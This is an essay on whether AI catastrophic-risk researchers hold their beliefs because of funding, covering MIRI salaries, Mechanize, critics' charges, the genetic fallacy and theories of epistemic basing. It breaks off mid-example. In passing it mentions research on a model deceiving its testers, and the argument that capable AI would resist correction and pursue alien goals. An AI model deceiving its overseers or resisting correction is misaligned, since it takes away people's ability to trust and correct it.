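# Motivated reasoning and AI risk researchers: how their beliefs began and what keeps them going

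## The charge, the reply from chronology, and three separate claims

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale. The starkest version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticise the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarise it as the claim that if companies go on training AI by anything like today's methods, the systems will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences once they are more powerful than people. Some others who worry about AI describe the danger more broadly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher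 who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

A catastrophe estimate is the probability that a person gives to such an outcome. Many people call it P(doom), a term that, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking. One person could consistently give different estimates depending on the outcome and the period in question. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of extinction by AI. A 2024 survey of AI researchers, which Alexander (2026) cites in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate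 Plot*, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An Anthropic safety researcher's estimate, which made headlines including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, covered only the next ten years.

Nobody can check a catastrophe estimate against a record. The Cosmos Institute contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone who doubted Graunt could redo the sums. A catastrophe estimate rests on a person's judgment of arguments and indirect evidence, which leaves a lot of room for that person's wishes to influence it.

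Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish to reach or keep a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. For example, a researcher who has built a career on the danger of AI might search for flaws in the methods of a paper that reports well-behaved models, but skim a paper that reports a model deceiving its testers and include it in the next talk. The researcher stops looking for evidence sooner when the answer is welcome. A year later, the researcher recalls the second paper more easily than the first. Finding flaws in papers is part of the job, so each of these steps can look like ordinary diligence, and the researcher usually doesn't notice the bias.

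An incentive here means anything a person gains by holding a belief. That includes pay, grants and a career, but also status and the company of people who think alike.

### What the critics say

The best-known recent statement of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's AI and crypto czar. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and puts the total at more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder in her account,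 replied that leaders across the political spectrum agree that AI poses unprecedented risks.

Sacks was talking about the public's beliefs, but the theory doesn't explain those well. As the student blogger Matthew Adelstein pointed out to Roytburg, most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. The charge applies to researchers only by extension, on the reasoning that if donors pay for the message, they also pay the people who work it out.

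In a September 2026 post on X, Kevin Bass criticises the researchers' employers directly. He alleges that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, depends on a pool of philanthropic money held largely in Anthropic stock, and so "cannot afford to disrupt that growth" (Bass, 2026). He also alleges that the same pool pays for journalism about AI doom, and that none of the organisations that depend on it can let the cycle end. These are allegations, but a general link between safety grants and the fortunes of AI companies is plausible. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a research nonprofit, Redwood Research, that runs on a $36 million grant, and a next wave of such funding that depends on AI companies listing on the stock market.

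Bass does not show which way the money would bias a tester. A tester whose income rises with Anthropic's share price has a reason to keep Anthropic healthy, which could mean talking up the power of its models, as Bass supposes, or just as easily finding them safe. Even if every allegation about the money were true, a reader would still not know whether to adjust the tester's catastrophe estimate down or up.

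Other critics accuse the companies themselves of marketing. In September 2026 the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue AI agents generate press and "impress potential investors". A month later, Serazio (2026) made a similar case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Marketers need not believe what they say. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, anticipated this charge. In a resignation note that Duncan (2026) quotes in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon is in a position to know, so the testimony is decent evidence against the marketing charge, but it has no force against a charge of motivated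 reasoning, because motivated reasoning produces earnest belief.

### Mechanize and MIRI

Sacks is an investor with close ties to Silicon Valley, so one could suspect his motives too. An argument on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, shows how quickly such suspicion can be turned back on whoever raises it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that is working to automate software engineering and hopes eventually to enable the automation of "all valuable work in the economy". In their essay, they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering parables instead of data, and of holding a theory that no observation could count against. When another user reposted the essay on the forum, a reader named Nick Laing called its arguments reasonable but did not trust them. He asked how the founders could be neutral when their business model was to speed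 AI up until people no longer did most valuable work.

Yarrow Bouchard, who had suggested the repost, replied that the logic "cuts both ways". MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. Bouchard's aim was to show how easily anyone can make the accusation, and Bouchard explicitly did not claim that money had shaped their views.

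The salary figures are right. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects the institute's tax filings, lists pay of $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares in 2024, up from $573,477 and $206,615 in 2023. Yudkowsky's high pay is recent. He earned $103,120 in 2014 and $188,233 in 2022, so his pay roughly tripled in 2023, long after he had become known for his views.

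Bouchard's prediction about the donors fits MIRI's accounts less well. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists contributions of $595,907 for 2024, slightly less than Yudkowsky's salary alone, and expenses of $6.5 million. The institute was living on reserves built up mainly in 2021, when donors gave $25.8 million, so a change of mind in 2024 would not have stopped the next pay cheque. But MIRI lost about $5 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million, enough for about three more years at the same rate. After that, it would need donors who believed in its work.

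The rest of the thread was about what these people could earn elsewhere. This is the better measure, because the financial incentive to hold a belief is the difference between what a person earns while holding it and what they would earn after dropping it. A former MIRI intern pointed out that safety researchers at OpenAI start at $310,000 to $460,000, plus equity. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, and another participant thought he could return to industry after a few weeks of study. On those assumptions, Soares earns no more by holding his beliefs than he would by dropping them, and may earn less. The participants disagreed about Yudkowsky. Some thought his skills would earn him far more than his current salary, while Bouchard doubted that he could do an entry-level job at a leading AI company. The founders of Mechanize stand to gain larger sums, but these are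 less certain because most of the money depends on the company succeeding.

Yudkowsky added that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, outside MIRI, partly so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. If the gift worked as intended, it weakened his financial incentive to keep his views, but it could not remove any incentive to protect his standing. One participant remarked that some circles see him as something of a prophet. One of the essay's authors thought that, in general, social groups influence people's views far more than money does.

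### The reply from chronology

The same author defended himself by pointing out that his core views on AI risk were on record in hundreds of comments and posts from 2023 onward, before Mechanize existed and before he had much to gain from them. Bouchard accepted this and added that the same kind of evidence favoured Yudkowsky. Both camps in the thread therefore ended up with the same defence, that their beliefs came before the money.

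Alexander makes the most developed recent case of this sort, against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. He argues that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. This is strong evidence against this particular theory, because the early warnings could not have been meant to promote companies that did not yet exist.

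People make the same reply on behalf of the field's founders as a group, those who argued publicly that AI posed a catastrophic risk before large dedicated funding began around 2015. If their record is as good as their defenders say, it shows that later grants and salaries did not cause their belief. It does not rule out other early incentives, such as the pleasure of belonging to a small group with a momentous idea. It also does not cover later entrants, who took up the work when grants and salaried posts already existed. Nor does it show how the money has affected the founders' beliefs since.

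One participant in the forum thread came close to this last point. The participant wrote that the Mechanize author's history showed he was not deceiving the public. But motivated reasoning is largely about deceiving oneself and keeping one's own story coherent, and people will give up a lot to do that. A long public record may add to the pressure, because it makes changing one's mind more embarrassing.

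### Three claims

"They believe it because they are paid to" can mean at least three things. Each is a claim about what would happen without the incentive, but the claims differ in when the incentive is missing and what would change.

The origin claim is that a person would not have come to hold the belief without the incentive. The maintenance claim is that the person would give up the belief if the incentive disappeared now and the evidence stayed the same. The inflation claim is that the person would still hold the belief without the incentive, but would assign it a lower probability.

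People hold catastrophe estimates as probabilities, so "giving up the belief" has to mean dropping below some threshold. A natural threshold is the estimate below which a person would no longer think the problem worth a career, which we can assume is 10%.

The origin claim can be true when the other two are false. A student with no opinion about AI takes a summer fellowship because it pays well, reads the arguments there, and puts the risk at 20%. Without the stipend, the student would never have thought about the question. Ten years later the former student teaches mathematics at a school, has no contact with the field, weighs the evidence fairly, and still puts the risk at 20%. The money is why the student formed the belief, but it no longer sustains the belief or raises the estimate.

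To illustrate the maintenance claim, suppose a researcher starts with a risk estimate of 20%, with no pay and no prospect of any, and later gets a salaried job in the field. Over the next ten years, the evidence is reassuring. Weighed fairly, it would lower the estimate to 8%, and the researcher would leave the field at anything below 10%. But the researcher looks harder for flaws in good news than in bad, as described earlier, and so gives the evidence half the weight it deserves.

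The arithmetic is easiest in odds. An estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 8% is odds of 1 to 11.5. To move a fair-minded person from one to the other, the evidence must be 11.5/4, or 2.875, times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is. This number is the likelihood ratio. Independent pieces of evidence multiply their ratios, so their logarithms add up, and giving evidence half its weight means halving the logarithm. That is the same as taking the square root of the ratio:

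- Fair weighing: 4 × 2.875 = 11.5, so the odds are 1 to 11.5 and the estimate is 8%.
- Half weight: 4 × √2.875 ≈ 6.8, so the odds are 1 to 6.8 and the estimate is about 13%.

The researcher's estimate stays at 13%. The belief did not begin with motivated reasoning, and the researcher has old, unpaid writings to prove it. The maintenance claim is still true, because the estimate would drop to 8% if the researcher gave up the post and everything that comes with it, then reviewed the same ten years of evidence without a stake in the answer. The old writings don't rebut this claim, because the distortion began after the last of them.

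Alexander lists people who gave up money and kept the belief, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. A departure like this comes much closer to testing the maintenance claim than an early essay does, because the person loses an incentive and keeps the belief. But it tests only the incentive that the person gave up, and a well-known dissenter may gain standing by leaving. It is also weak evidence about the colleagues who stayed.

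The inflation claim describes a milder fault. Another researcher, who also began unpaid at 20%, might now state 30% where a fair weighing of the evidence gives 20%. Without the incentive, this person would still be well above 10% and still in the field, so the origin and maintenance claims are both false and only the estimate is wrong. The bias is as large as in the previous case, since going from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 1.7, as does going from 8% to 13%. But there it keeps a researcher in a field they would have left if they had weighed the evidence fairly, while here it only makes a researcher overstate the risk.

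## When the origin of a belief bears on its truth

The three claims are about how an incentive affects a researcher, not about AI itself. All three could be true of everyone in the field even if AI is exactly as dangerous as they believe. But critics usually bring up the money to discredit the belief, which requires a further inference from how the belief arose to whether it is true. The standard objection is that this inference commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true only by its origin.

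### Discovery and justification

The term "genetic fallacy" probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s, according to Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*. Philosophers first used it for the mistake of treating a scientific theory's history as if it were an analysis of the theory's logic. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel warned against this in their 1934 logic textbook, and in 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms people still use to discuss it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) explains them with Reichenbach's example of a physicist. The context of discovery is how the physicist actually finds a theorem, perhaps by a lucky guess or out of a wish to beat a rival. The context of justification is the argument the physicist then presents to the public to show how the facts support the theorem. Psychologists and historians can study the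 discovery, but anyone who wants to know whether the theorem is right has to examine the argument.

Reichenbach may have had a political reason for keeping the two apart. Ward reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted to rule out any distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. If nothing about the person who proposes a hypothesis affects its validity, then it doesn't matter whether that person is Jewish.

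The same fact can both cause a belief and be a good reason for it, as when a driver hears a clunking noise and concludes that the car needs servicing.

### Klement's arguments from origins

A belief is probably true if it comes from a process that produces far more true beliefs than false ones. Suppose someone with good eyesight believes that a cat is on the mat because they saw it from a few feet away in broad daylight. People who form beliefs in this way are almost always right, so the cat is probably on the mat. This is a strong argument from the origin of a belief, even though the origin has no effect on whether the cat is there. As Klement points out, the cat's location doesn't depend on whether the believer is a priest or a convict, or on whether the belief came from looking or from a blow to the head.

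The reverse argument is that a belief is probably false if it came from an anti-reliable process, meaning one that produces far more false beliefs than true ones. The logic is just as good, but people can rarely use this argument because so few processes are wrong more often than right. One of Klement's rare examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. A Magic 8 Ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, isn't anti-reliable because it is right about half the time. Klement puts wishful thinking in the same class as the toy, since it is obviously unreliable but there is little reason to think it anti-reliable.

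Suppose motivated reasoning would lead a researcher to call AI dangerous whatever the evidence. Their conclusion would then be no evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could still be true. To show that such reasoning tends to produce false conclusions, a critic would have to assume that AI is safe, which is the point in dispute, or produce a record of similar warnings that proved false. A record of extinction warnings would be biased toward false ones, because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

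Evidence that a source is unreliable undercuts its claim by removing support for it, while evidence that the source is anti-reliable rebuts the claim by suggesting that it is false. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then hears that the experts are alarmed. Whether and how the reader should revise that estimate depends on how likely the experts were to be alarmed with and without a catastrophe coming.

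| How the experts form their view | Chance they are alarmed if catastrophe is coming | Chance they are alarmed if it is not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the evidence fairly well | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| They follow the money, whatever the evidence | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| They tend to get it backwards | 20% | 80% | 3% |

A reader who trusted the experts and raised their estimate to 31% should return to 10% on discovering that money alone determines what the experts say. That discovery is not evidence that AI is safe, so it gives no reason to go below 10%. The reader would have such a reason only if the experts were more likely to raise the alarm when AI was safe than when it was dangerous. Real incentives are likely to be weaker than the ones in the table. If money raised the chance of a false alarm from 20% to only 50%, the experts' alarm would still be some evidence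 of danger, and the reader's estimate would be about 15%.

People seldom know how a belief arose, so they often have to guess at the best explanation. Klement thinks that many arguments in philosophy and everyday life start from such a guess. For example, someone is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember where they learned it. They know that they don't pick up such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that they learned it from a newspaper or another reliable source, and therefore it is probably true. Klement calls this inference from a belief's existence to its truth "self-referential abduction", abduction being the usual name for reasoning to the best explanation.

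One reply to such an argument looks much like the genetic fallacy. Suppose a mathematician finishes an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether it is right. The mathematician is usually right about proofs, so the best explanation of their confidence is that the proof works. Then a colleague points out that the mathematician wrote it under pressure to publish. The colleague has not found an error, and the theorem may well be true. But the mathematician can no longer rely on their usual record, because they built it in calmer conditions.

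The colleague's reply is valid because the mathematician is arguing from the existence of a belief. Any such argument depends on the premise that the best explanation of the belief is that it came from the facts or from a reliable process. If another explanation is better, that premise is false and the argument is unsound. The belief may still be true, and other arguments may support it.

### Three arguments about pay

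The crudest version of the charge is that researchers believe in catastrophic risk because they are paid to, so the belief is false. Even if that is why they believe it, the conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, that people's beliefs are false when they are paid to hold them.

Ward shows the problem with adding a premise like this. He imagines a man, Jason, who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because of a childhood head injury. A critic could argue that Jason's belief is false because every belief caused by a childhood head injury is false. This argument is valid, but the cube root of 27 is 3, so the added premise must be false. The weaker premise that most such beliefs are false is less absurd, but someone would have to check whether it is true. The same applies to beliefs that people's jobs depend on. A bridge inspector would be out of work if no bridges were dangerous,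 but that doesn't make it likely that a reported crack is imaginary.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether it is profitable to discuss the danger from AI has no bearing on whether the danger is real. They ask readers to look at the technology and the arguments instead of chief executives' motives. Both points appear in the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*.

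But on the same page they also appeal to the alarm of experts, citing a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and hundreds of visibly nervous researchers. It is natural to think that alarming evidence best explains why so many experts are alarmed. This is Klement's self-referential abduction, and money is relevant here because if incentives explain the experts' alarm better than the evidence does, the argument from their alarm is unsound.

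*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, offers an explanation of this kind. The writer asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers" and answers that there are incentives for doomsaying. The writer has already called the dangers unrealistic, and thinks the extreme warnings are based more on science fiction than on science. The incentives are meant to explain how informed people could be so wrong, and they add nothing to the case that the dangers are unrealistic. They could still reassure a reader who rejects the arguments but is bothered by how many experts accept them.

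Naming an incentive is not enough to defeat the argument from expert alarm. A critic also has to show that the incentive applies to the experts in question and explains their alarm better than the evidence of risk does. Safety grants might explain the views of a researcher who lives on them, but not those of a professor who has never had one. For the professor, the critic needs another explanation, such as a taste for attention, and a reason to believe it. A critic who has a separate explanation for every alarmed expert may be engaged in motivated reasoning too.

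Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people report by attributing biases to them, and asks how often it can help someone to keep a belief rationally when others disagree. The difficulty, as "Including Ourselves" suggests, is that someone who dismisses the alarmed experts as biased, and so goes on thinking that AI is safe, is assuming that their own judgment is less biased than the experts'.

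Defenders of the field sometimes reverse the argument from pay, saying that the risk must be real because the founders believed in it when nobody paid them to. An example from Klement applies here. A politician supports gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to conclude that her position is wrong. If she took the same position even though it cost her campaign contributions, we might admire her courage, but it would be just as much of a fallacy to conclude that she is right, since people have made sacrifices for all sorts of false beliefs.

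If the founders held their views before the money came, that answers one objection to their testimony, but it doesn't otherwise strengthen their testimony. How much weight it deserves still depends on how good their reasoning was.

### White and Ward on debunking

Good reasons for a belief are also causes of it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with someone who thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby is named Owen. The memory largely sustains the belief and also justifies it. Pointing out what caused a belief is therefore not enough to criticize it. The critic has to show that the cause is a bad one, and White distinguishes two ways it could do harm.

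Some facts prevent a belief from being justified even if the believer doesn't know them. A new employee who accepts a 20% catastrophe estimate only because everyone at the office does, and who has never looked at an argument for it, may not be justified in holding it, even if they never realize that this is why they believe it. Other facts remove a justification only once the believer learns them. A reader may reasonably trust a careful-looking report on AI risk until they learn that the funder held back every reassuring result. They then need some other reason to believe the report.

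White doubts that a belief's causal history often debunks it by itself. A safety researcher might admit that they would think differently if they had gone to work for an AI company instead. Part of the discomfort in admitting this comes from knowing that informed people at AI companies disagree, which the researcher could have known without thinking about careers. The career history is a further reason for doubt if it gives the researcher grounds to suspect that they have weighed the evidence badly. But then the evidence of bad reasoning undermines the belief, and the critic has to supply that evidence.

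Ward is more open to this kind of criticism, provided the critic doesn't try to prove too much. He thinks a critic can show that one of the premises behind a belief is false, or that we don't yet have good reason to assume that premise is true, but he gives up the claim that a suspect origin shows the belief itself to be false. His main example is medical research. When a drug company pays for a study that favours its drug, critics can fairly point out that funding sometimes influences published results. The results may still be correct, and other researchers may support them with better evidence, but readers have a reason to check the methods more carefully.

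Ward insists that this kind of criticism be made case by case, which is a demanding standard for the charge against AI risk researchers. A critic would have to pick out a premise that researchers accept too easily, such as the premise that AI systems trained by today's methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and show that the field's financial incentives bear on that premise. Saying that the field has a lot of money isn't enough. A reader who can examine the premise directly should do so. The researchers' motives matter most to readers who can't, and who have to take somebody's word for it.

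In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further than Ward and argues that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only if there is rock-solid independent evidence for it. Nazi Germany introduced the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans in other countries. The argument was worthless because we have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful. But if a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and we learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, we stop taking him seriously, even though his claim could still be true.

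Ward uses a similar case to make the opposite point. A man with paranoid schizophrenia believes that someone is monitoring everything he does. His illness explains the belief but also makes it more likely to be true, because people who worry about his welfare may well be watching him. The two cases differ because, even if we ignore what the man says, we know that many ill people have anxious relatives, while hardly anyone is in contact with the CIA.

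The evidence for catastrophic AI risk is far weaker than the evidence that smoking causes cancer, so by Boudry's standard it is legitimate to question the researchers' motives. But evidence comes in degrees, and some arguments and experiments on AI risk can be judged without trusting the researchers. Readers who find these persuasive have little reason to change their minds when they learn about the grants. Readers who have relied almost entirely on the experts should become much less confident in the risk if the charge is true. This is one reason people disagree about how much the accusation matters.

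### How people respond to explanations of belief

Philosophers argue about when an explanation of a belief ought to debunk it. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo tested when people think it does. They ran five experiments with American adults recruited online. In the first, 173 participants read about a man called Michael who holds a scientific, religious or moral belief, such as that there is a God. A brain scan shows activity in a particular region when he expresses it. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, whether this should make Michael less or more confident in his belief.

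The average answer was 1.36 when a textbook linked the region to true beliefs and −0.40 when it linked the region to false beliefs. So participants did take the reliability of the source into account, much as they should under Klement's argument forms. Surprisingly, a third group read only that the region was active during beliefs of that kind, which has no bearing on whether Michael is right, but still thought he should become more confident, by 0.83 on average.

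The researchers suspected that people had taken the neutral description to mean that Michael's brain was working properly, and had treated this as a sign that his belief was true. In the second experiment, they told 107 participants that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. Participants still thought that Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally (0.75), but not if it was working abnormally (−0.06). A third experiment found a similar difference with explanations from genetics and from cognitive and developmental psychology. The fourth separated two meanings of "normal", common and working properly. Participants thought that Michael should become more confident in God if the brain activity behind his belief came from a system doing what it had evolved to do (0.39), and less confident if it came from a defect (−0.45). Whether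 the activity was common or rare made no difference.

In the last experiment, 539 people read about the discovery of a brain-based explanation for belief in God or for atheism, then judged the discovery itself, including whether it needed replicating. Atheists were more sceptical of a finding that traced atheism to abnormal brain activity than of one that traced it to normal activity. For belief in God, they were more sceptical when the finding traced it to normal activity. Theists showed no clear difference in either case.

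Plunkett and colleagues did not test explanations that cite money or the kind of wishful thinking Freud used to explain religion, so their results apply to the charge against AI researchers only by analogy. If the analogy holds, "they are paid to believe it" could sound like a refutation just because it suggests that something has gone wrong in the believer, even if it does not make the belief less likely to be true. People who already think AI is safe may accept the explanation too easily, and the researchers it describes may resist it too hard.

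### What the fallacy label leaves open

Defenders of the field are right to call it a fallacy when critics infer from researchers' pay alone that their belief is false. But the maintenance claim doesn't depend on that inference. It concerns what sustains the belief now, which may differ from what first produced it, so it could hold even if the belief is true. To answer it, a defender has to show that the researcher would still hold the belief without the incentive. Pointing out that motives don't affect the truth doesn't answer the claim, because the critic can agree.

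The inflation claim is even further from the fallacy. A critic who suspects that incentives have raised a researcher's estimate isn't inferring that the danger is unreal, and may be very worried about it. Whether the suspicion is right depends on whether incentives change how people weigh evidence, and by how much, which experiments can test.

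## What a belief rests on now

Most researchers who fear an AI catastrophe can give an argument for their view. A critic who makes the maintenance claim says that this argument isn't what keeps the researcher believing, and can say so without finding anything wrong with the argument. To settle whether the critic is right, we have to know which reasons the belief rests on. Philosophers call the connection between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it the basing relation.

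In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in an epistemology course and so have equally strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of that evidence, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Both have what philosophers call propositional justification, which means having good reasons for a belief, but only Anna has doxastic justification, which means believing for those reasons. A safety researcher could likewise have good evidence of danger but believe in the danger for some other reason, and showing that the evidence is good would not then show that the researcher's belief is based on it.

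A belief can also rest on a bad reason. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter imagine Sam, who believes it will rain today because her weekly horoscope predicted rain and she hasn't seen any yet. Her belief rests on the horoscope. In another version, she has seen a reliable forecast of a 95% chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts. She simply woke up feeling sure, so her belief rests on nothing, even though the forecast is an excellent reason for it.

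### Four researchers

The main theories of basing agree about simple cases like these but disagree about people with mixed reasons and motives, such as the four invented researchers below. All four work for an AI safety nonprofit and believe that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. They have also heard the same argument for that belief: nobody knows how to give a very capable AI system the goals its makers intend, and such a system would resist correction.

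- The argument persuaded Ruth in 2006, when nobody was paying her, and it would keep her believing if her pay stopped. She has also grown so attached to the job that her wish to keep it would now be enough by itself.
- The argument persuaded Henrik in 2006 as well. He has since forgotten how it went, and he has never gone back to check it.
- Mei took the job because she needed one, and came to believe in the risk because it is uncomfortable to spend one's days on a problem one thinks imaginary. Two years later she studied the argument, and it would now keep her believing without the pay.
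- Carl's history is the same as Mei's, and he also thinks the argument is good. But if his pay stopped, he would drop the belief.

Mei and Carl might give the same talk with equal sincerity. The job explains how both of them came to believe what they do, but it sustains only Carl's belief now.

### Sustaining causes and forgotten ones

On the most popular view, a belief rests on whatever causes it to continue. In Paul Moser's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes it, a belief in P rests on a reason Q when believing Q and associating Q with P causally sustain the belief "in a nondeviant manner." To associate them, a person must at some time have been aware that Q supports P, and must still be disposed to think of Q when considering the evidence for P. The encyclopedia compares a sustaining reason to a rope that holds up a hanging plant.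 On this view, Mei's belief rests on the argument because the argument sustains it now, even though the belief began with a job.

The difficulty is that Moser doesn't explain how to tell a deviant causal route from a "nondeviant" one. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for thinking so. Something similar could happen to Carl. If he explains the argument well, he keeps his job, and the job keeps him believing. The argument then helps to sustain his belief, but by a deviant route.

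Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, objects that Moser also requires too much awareness. Someone may learn from an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots and realise only later that the belief had rested all along on the assumption that the textbook was reliable.

Henrik's case is different because he has forgotten the argument, so it can't be sustaining his belief. But most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, and they still seem justified in believing it. Alvin Goldman has used such cases of forgotten evidence to argue about justification. They suggest a rival view, that a belief rests on the reason that originally produced it, whether or not the person still remembers that reason.

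This fails as a complete theory. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the literature, rejects it because people can gain new bases for a belief and lose old ones. If the theory were true, Mei's belief could never rest on the argument, however carefully she studied it. A more modest view is that an original reason is one kind of basis among others, but this has the odd result that a belief can rest on a reason the person no longer has.

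A defender of sustaining causes can handle the tigers example in another way. A person may reason that a belief is probably true because they feel sure of it and such feelings have usually been right. This reasoning works well for geography, where people often find out whether they remembered correctly. It works much less well for Henrik, because nobody has a record of being right about AI catastrophes that would justify trusting the feeling.

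### McCain's test

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, tries to do without an undefined notion of deviance. The idea is to imagine an ideal experiment on a person's mind. An intervention changes one thing, such as whether the person has a certain reason, without affecting the belief by any other route. A belief then rests on a set of reasons, in the sense required for doxastic justification, if it meets three conditions:

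- Each reason is a direct cause of the belief. With everything else held fixed at some setting, changing the reason could change the belief.
- Each reason is an actual cause. Changing it makes a difference in the case at hand, where one may vary other causes only within limits that would have left the belief as it is.
- The reasons are sufficient together. If they stayed as they are and every other direct cause disappeared, the person would still believe.

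A direct cause can fail to be an actual one. Suppose an agent plants an incendiary device that malfunctions, and a short circuit then starts the fire. The device could have started the fire directly, but it did not actually cause it.

This account now gives the right answer for Plantinga's scalded man. With the scald held fixed, whether he sees Sylvia makes no difference to whether he thinks his leg hurts. Carl's talks don't count either, because with the job held fixed, they can't affect the belief.

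Ruth is a harder case because either the argument or her wish to keep the job would be enough to sustain her belief. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A simple test asks whether she would stop believing if she no longer accepted the argument. She wouldn't, so the test implies that her belief doesn't rest on it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account that seems to give the same answer, since it roughly requires that a person be disposed to revise or give up a belief on losing the reason for it. Evans, in *The problem of the basing relation*, likewise starts from the observation that people keep or lose beliefs along with their bases.

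McCain discusses a woman much like Ruth, who has good reasons for a belief but also can't help thinking wishfully about it. Her belief passes the test because her reasons would sustain it if the wishful thinking stopped. This seems right, since wishes probably influence a great many ordinary beliefs, and if any such influence disqualified a belief, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything.

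McCain's requirement that reasons be sufficient is close to a denial of the maintenance claim, but it is stricter. The maintenance claim concerns only the incentive, while McCain's test sets aside everything else too, including stubbornness and old habit, and leaves only the reasons. If someone would keep believing without pay out of stubbornness, the maintenance claim is false of them, but they still fail McCain's test.

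Counting only direct causes creates a problem for the interventionist account. Suppose a researcher infers from some evidence that AI progress will be fast, and from this that disaster is likely. On this account, the belief in disaster rests only on the belief in fast progress, not on the evidence for it. McCain replies that the belief in disaster still depends on that evidence, because the belief in fast progress needs justification of its own. Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, raises a "Direct Cause Problem" against the account, as well as an "Infection Problem" about whether it can capture features that undermine a belief's justification. For AI researchers, the test needs to be applied at each step, because a wish may have no direct effect on the belief in disaster but still do a great deal to sustain the belief in fast progress.

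### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971, Keith Lehrer published a case that seems to show that a reason need not cause a belief at all. In the case, all the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight murders, and everyone else believes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it.

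The lawyer then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the cards were right about his client's innocence, and he recognises that it does. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. Only his faith in the cards, and not the reasoning, can overcome this desire. If he lost that faith, he would go back to doubting his client's innocence despite the proof.

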